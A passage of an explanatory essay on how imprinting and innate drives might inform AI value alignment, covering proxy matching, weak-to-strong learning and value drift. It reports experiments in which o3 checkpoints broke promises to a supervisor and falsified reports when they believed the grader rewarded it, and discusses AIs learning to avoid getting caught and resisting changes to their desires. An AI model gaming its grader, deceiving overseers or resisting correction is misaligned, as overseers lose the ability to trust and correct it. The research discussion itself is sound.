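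Byrnes was not surprised that heritability rises with age, because people with similar innate reward functions may gradually settle into similar lives as they discover what suits them. A sheltered child disposed towards authoritarian ideas, for instance, cannot adopt them before encountering them. Byrnes also thinks that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, but that learning has to set its fine connections. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope similarly said that the genome specifies the structure of the cortex at birth, but that this structure stores little information about behaviour.

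Turner answered a similar objection by pointing to mathematical ability, which is heritable. He doubts that genes encode any mathematics, since our ancestors faced little selection for it. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect. Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a given trait, including values. In his view, shard theory is about how genes have this influence and does not predict its size, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

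These replies largely answer the objection, because heritability concerns differences between individuals, not mechanisms. Genes clearly help give chicks a tendency to imprint, but if every chick has that tendency, its heritability could be close to zero. A value could also be highly heritable even if no innate circuit detects the concept it involves. Miller's evidence is a better argument against the idea that the cortex starts out blank, but neither Byrnes nor Pope defends that idea.

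### Turner's changing estimate

Turner first gave a probability of less than 4% that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether a person is thinking about other people. After talking with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, he put the chance that the genome accesses "several interesting mental events" at about 8%. He described this as an increase from 4%, although the new claim was broader. He still thought it highly implausible that the genome accesses most such events.

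On 29 August 2022 he lowered the figure to 3%, partly because of arguments from the 1950s about animal behaviour. Lorenz had treated pecking in chicks as innate, but the psychologist Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the embryo makes in the egg. Lehrman objected that calling a behaviour innate does not explain how it develops. His objection is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it has little bearing on whether an innate circuit can find a learned concept.

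Gradient routing led Turner to raise his estimate to 30% in October 2024, presumably for the same claim about several mental events. In this method of training neural networks, designers control which parts of a network each training example can change. What the network learns from those examples tends to end up in the chosen part, even though nobody specified how to encode it. Turner said it was unclear whether the genome can or does direct learning to particular areas of the cortex in this way, but that it seemed possible. If it does, some concepts would form in roughly predictable places, which would weaken the third step of his argument. The IMM suggests that something similar can happen in a chick, at least at the scale of a brain region.

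### What counts as reaching a concept?

Everyone in this exchange accepts that crude access to the senses can be enough to create an attachment, but they disagree about how to describe it. One commenter suggested that a genome could specify a face detector, store the face an infant sees most and link that face to reward. The system would usually find a parent but make mistakes in cases such as adoption, much as a gosling does when it follows a person. Someone replying under Turner's essay agreed that a genome could do this, but denied that doing so would amount to locating the concept of "family" in the learned world-model.

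Part of this disagreement is about words. Ngo warned that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification. Another commenter proposed a test that avoids this question. If a gene changed how its carriers thought about seeking power and had no other visible effect, the genome would have fine control over that concept, however indirect the mechanism. Pope replied that the mechanism matters because AI designers would try to adapt it.

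A more substantial question is whether the same approach works for things with no outward sign. One critic of Turner argued that it does, because animals had circuits for regulating the body long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, which ties its concepts to those older circuits. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. Cannell also thinks that evolution solved the problem, and he extends the explanation of imprinting to jealousy and empathy. Imprinting in birds cannot settle this, because a chick can see and hear a hen. A stronger test would be an innate drive aimed at something like cheating, which people can recognise in situations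 that look and sound nothing alike.

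## What carries over to training AI systems?

Jacob Cannell has made the most direct proposal for using the mechanism behind imprinting in AI. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he argues that an AI system that grows up among other agents will learn what they value, because it cannot predict their behaviour otherwise. Making the system care about those values is harder. Designers would have to connect its goals to the part of its world-model that represents what others want. This is the same grounding problem as connecting a chick's innate drive to its learned concept of the hen.

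### Proxy matching

Cannell thinks that evolution solved the problem through "correlation-guided proxy matching", which works like this:

1. An old, mostly fixed part of the brain contains a circuit that roughly tracks some concept. In a chick, this might be a simple mother detector.
2. A newer part of the brain, which learns from experience, develops its own circuit for the same concept.
3. The two circuits tend to be active at the same moments, and this correlation allows the fixed circuit to connect to the learned one.
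4. The learned circuit goes on improving, and the drive benefits from each improvement.

Byrnes's assessor is one way to carry out the third step. It doesn't fit the fourth, because it stops changing when the sensitive period ends, whereas Cannell expects the drive to keep adjusting as the concept changes.

The match has to happen early, while the learned circuit is still simple enough to resemble the fixed one. It also depends on early life being roughly normal for the species. Cannell regards imprinting as one instance of proxy matching, and expects it to go wrong when early life differs too much from ancestral conditions.

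AI designers could try to copy the many cues that human empathy relies on, but Cannell suggests a shortcut. Designers would train some early agents in a simulated world, find the circuits that represent other agents' values, and cut away the rest. They would then build those circuits into the next agent as its fixed proxy. Evolution could not do this because it had no way to copy a learned circuit from one animal's brain to another's.

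The agent would also need a motive for learning before it understood anyone else. Cannell proposes "empowerment", roughly a drive to gain control and keep one's options open. Concern for others would gradually take over as the agent matured, which Cannell admits is tricky to balance. A chick becomes attached when it can do very little, but this agent might already be capable when its motives are due to change, and have reasons to resist. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that an AI with long-term goals will usually try to keep its desires as they are. He compares it to a man leading a years-long disarmament project who would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is.

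### Would the AI want the right thing?

Byrnes largely endorses proxy matching. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he calls it "very much on the right track". He has doubts about how to build the proxy and what goals the finished system would have.

In a separate discussion, Byrnes asked Cannell what code would compute the proxy in the real world, and whether someone could write it today, walk around town and see what it outputs in different situations. Cannell answered that researchers could either work out how human empathy uses facial expressions, gaze, tone of voice and pupil size, or extract learned circuits from earlier agents. Byrnes replied that they mostly agreed, but he expects the first route to take more work than Cannell expects. He loosely guesses that people have about 30 separate innate social reactions, and suspects that Cannell has something like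 five in mind. He thinks the second route is worth trying, but sees no strong reason to be confident that it will work.

Byrnes also objects to asking separately whether a goal is good and whether training will instil it, because training with a particular proxy in a particular environment will produce an AI whose goals do not exactly match what the designers had in mind. He would ask only whether the goals the AI ends up with are ones we want it to have.

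Cannell suggests that an AI could aim to empower people, since having more options helps with almost any long-term goal. Byrnes worries that such an AI might discover that clever contracts make people more powerful than trust and friendship do, and then remove those feelings from people. Cannell answers that the AI could also use a learned model of what people want in the short term, and a conservative idea of what counts as humanity, so that it would not gain by changing people too much. But both safeguards depend on learned concepts, so designers would have to solve the grounding problem for them too.

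### Learning from bad labels

Proxy matching also assumes that a crude detector can train a better one. Cannell himself questioned this. He imagined a set of pictures, 20% of them showing cats, labeled by a poor cat detector, and asked whether a model trained on those labels could become a good cat detector.

Suppose the poor detector labels 70% of cats and 20% of everything else as "cat". In a set of 100 pictures, 20 of them cats, it labels 14 cats correctly and 16 other pictures wrongly, so more than half of its "cat" labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered evenly, the model can still learn that cats get the label far more often than anything else does. But if the 16 errors are all the small dogs in the set, small dogs get the label more reliably than cats do. This is the same problem as with the dog that always set off the chick's detector.

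Cannell's remedy uses the brain's general model of what the world looks like. The new detector would accept a picture only if it resembles those the old detector labelled as cats and also lies close to the examples in the training set. It could then reject a stuffed animal that would have fooled the old detector, because the training set contained nothing like it. This should help with unfamiliar objects, but it is less clear how it would help with the small dogs, which were already in the training set.

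AI researchers study a similar question under the name "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. Their experiments show that a learner can often outperform a crude teacher, though the experiments are not about imprinting. In a simulated task in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a strong model trained on 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly but did only about as well as its teacher on new examples. With 2,000 labels, it did better than its teacher. *DC-W2S* (2026), which applies the approach to biological reasoning, attributes such gains to the strong model's better internal representations. Cannell's remedy relies on much the same advantage.

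A model can outperform its teacher and still not learn the right answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that recent theory attributes this partly to systematic mistakes inherited from the teacher. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that, in its framework, training on biased labels does not reliably lead to the right answer, however much data the model gets. A chick can tolerate some error as long as it stays near the right hen, but an AI that acts on a slightly wrong idea of human welfare could do far more damage.

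### Human welfare is harder to detect than a hen

A hen is large and moves around, so a crude circuit can detect her. Human welfare has no sign that simple. Smiles and cries are clues, but Byrnes points out that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could force people to produce them.

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* proposes that brains may reach such targets through "transient empathetic simulation". Suppose an assessor has learned to predict when a person will cringe. It responds strongly to the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same concepts, so the assessor responds to it more weakly. The person's innate circuits therefore receive a sign of what someone else feels, although they contain no concept of other people's feelings. They can combine this sign with other information, such as how much the person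 likes the other man. The result is not always kind, since a sign of someone else's happiness can produce envy.

The innate circuits would need to distinguish this echo from the fleeting feelings people have when they imagine their own future. Learning would also be a problem, because the observer never gets punched, so ordinary corrections would gradually train the assessor to stop responding to other people's pain. Byrnes suggests that another assessor, trained by simple cues such as faces and voices, detects when someone is paying attention to another person. The innate circuits could then recognise the echo and withhold the corrections. In this scheme, the crude detector only has to register that a person is there, not whether the person is doing well.

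Byrnes's evidence is thin. He thinks the idea matches his experience and follows naturally from the rest of his model, and he sees no other way to build most social instincts. The mechanism would also be difficult to transfer to AI, because the echo depends on the observer having similar feelings, and a system with nothing like pain would not cringe at someone else's. Even if the mechanism worked, the AI might care about the wrong beings. Byrnes lists the wrong "moral circle" as a possible failure in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

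### Evolution had more chances to fail

Evolution could refine the chick's detector over many generations because chicks that followed the wrong thing were less likely to survive. This selection happened in the conditions chicks had to cope with, usually with a hen nearby. AI designers have far fewer attempts, and their systems may face conditions that nobody has tested. A badly trained AI could also harm many people, whereas a badly imprinted chick mostly harms itself.

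Cannell replies that designers can run many trials in simulation. Byrnes agrees that some trial and error is probably unavoidable. In a comment on *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), he says that people vary in how strong their innate drives are, and that extremes in either direction cause serious psychological problems. He would not know how to find the right strengths without data. But trying many reward functions helps only if some of them are safe. Otherwise, he says, the designers are searching a "100-dimensional snake pit". Tests will also differ from the real world in ways that matter. For example, an AI could learn compassion for the other AIs in its training environment but remain indifferent to humans.

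### A chick does not try to please its detector

Chicks will press a pedal to see a flashing light, which presumably sets off the same sort of detector a hen does. A chick doesn't know that it has a detector, but an AI system can learn that something grades its work, and may then pursue good grades instead of what its designers wanted. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying looks the same to a learner as a penalty for getting caught. He expects an AI to first learn to avoid getting caught, because getting caught is more directly connected to how people visibly react.

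This problem already affects language models. Developers don't train them in the way that Byrnes thinks brains learn, but they do train them partly with rewards, so the models can also learn to pursue the reward itself. According to an essay in Asterisk, if language models can reach general intelligence without a more brain-like design, AI safety researchers can learn little from Byrnes's model of the brain. Byrnes expects that language models can't reach general intelligence without such a design.

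Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in research by Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model that wants to please its grader usually behaves just like one that wants to do what its users or developers intend. To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain style of code while users, say, preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated:

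grader gap = how often the first copy used the style − how often the second copy used it

A large positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to give the grader and the users opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might infer that users shared them.

The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the trend was clear on some tests but weak or mixed on others.

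The researchers then set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its work. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
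| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports. The researchers examined several explanations for the change, including that the later version had absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for it. These versions had no safety training, so we cannot tell from the figures how often OpenAI's released o3 would break a promise, but the results show that a model's honesty can come to depend heavily on what it thinks the grader rewards.

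A capable AI designed like Byrnes's imprinting circuit might look for things that raise its score, whether or not they are what its designers intended. At first the chick gets labels without having to earn them, but later it is rewarded for being near whatever the assessor scores highly.

### What happens when the world-model changes?

A commenter on Byrnes's imprinting chapter raised a different problem, which is that the rest of the brain keeps learning after the assessor has stopped. If the brain's representation of the mother changes, the assessor may gradually stop recognising her. It would also miss useful things the bird learns later, such as her smell. The commenter thought this mattered even more for a fast-learning AI, whose concept of kindness could change a lot after its assessor had stopped learning.

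The assessor could instead keep learning from its own outputs. Byrnes considered a rule under which an assessor that gives a probability above 95% that the mother is in view adjusts itself to give 100%. This might help it keep recognizing the real mother as the learned representation of her changed. But it might also "gradually go off the rails" and start responding to patterns in noise, because no independent signal would correct it.

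Chicks seem able to follow gradual change, as they did when experimenters swapped the coloured balls one at a time. In an AI, similar small steps could turn kindness into something its designers would not recognise.

Byrnes was not sure that the problem was real, since new learning disrupts old knowledge less in brains than in artificial neural networks. That reason for doubt does not apply to AI systems built on such networks. He also suggested that the imprinting mechanism might eventually switch off, and that an older goose might then rely on another drive, such as a desire to stay with familiar geese. If the same happened in an AI, it would also need a replacement drive, and its designers would have to make sure that the new drive pointed towards the same values.

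### When should desires stop changing?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes treats this as a general dilemma. An AI has to keep learning about the world, but its designers could stop or limit the updates that align its desires with the reward function. If those updates continue, the AI learns to exploit the reward function's mistakes, but if they stop, its desires remain based on concepts that may not fit what it learns later. He thinks freezing all desires at a set time would be too crude, and instead looks at ways to pause only some updates.

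He suggests that human compassion works this way. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch train a model to recognise when someone is thinking about a person. The model learns only when those detectors register a person, but it keeps responding at other times, so people can learn compassion from those around them without unlearning it whenever their friends are away. This partly answers the drift objection, because the model gets new examples whenever someone meets other people, whereas the imprinting assessor gets none after the sensitive period.

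*Reward Function Design: a starter pack* uses a spider to explain why the learned model must itself be able to trigger reward. An innate detector can respond to a big spider in view, but not to the knowledge that one is nearby. If the detector were the only source of the unpleasant feeling, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn that unseen spiders are fine. If a learned model also produces the feeling, the person keeps avoiding the spider even when it is out of sight. In the same way, someone can be upset by the suffering of a friend who is far away.

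This still leaves the problem of what an AI should do when its concepts no longer clearly apply. Suppose designers find an AI's concept of "human flourishing" and make the AI want flourishing. People considering whether some strange future would count as flourishing can consult their own feelings about it. Byrnes argues that the AI would have no such feelings unless its designers had also given it human-like social instincts, so it might form a preference almost at random.

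A commenter was less pessimistic, noting that models such as Claude Opus can already reason about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions. The commenter also thought that people learn much of their morality from culture. For most of history, few people objected to slavery even when they saw slaves suffer every day, so innate compassion was evidently not enough. On unfamiliar questions, Byrnes says in a footnote that language models can judge strange science-fiction scenarios because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. But he expects the future to contain things as new to us as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.
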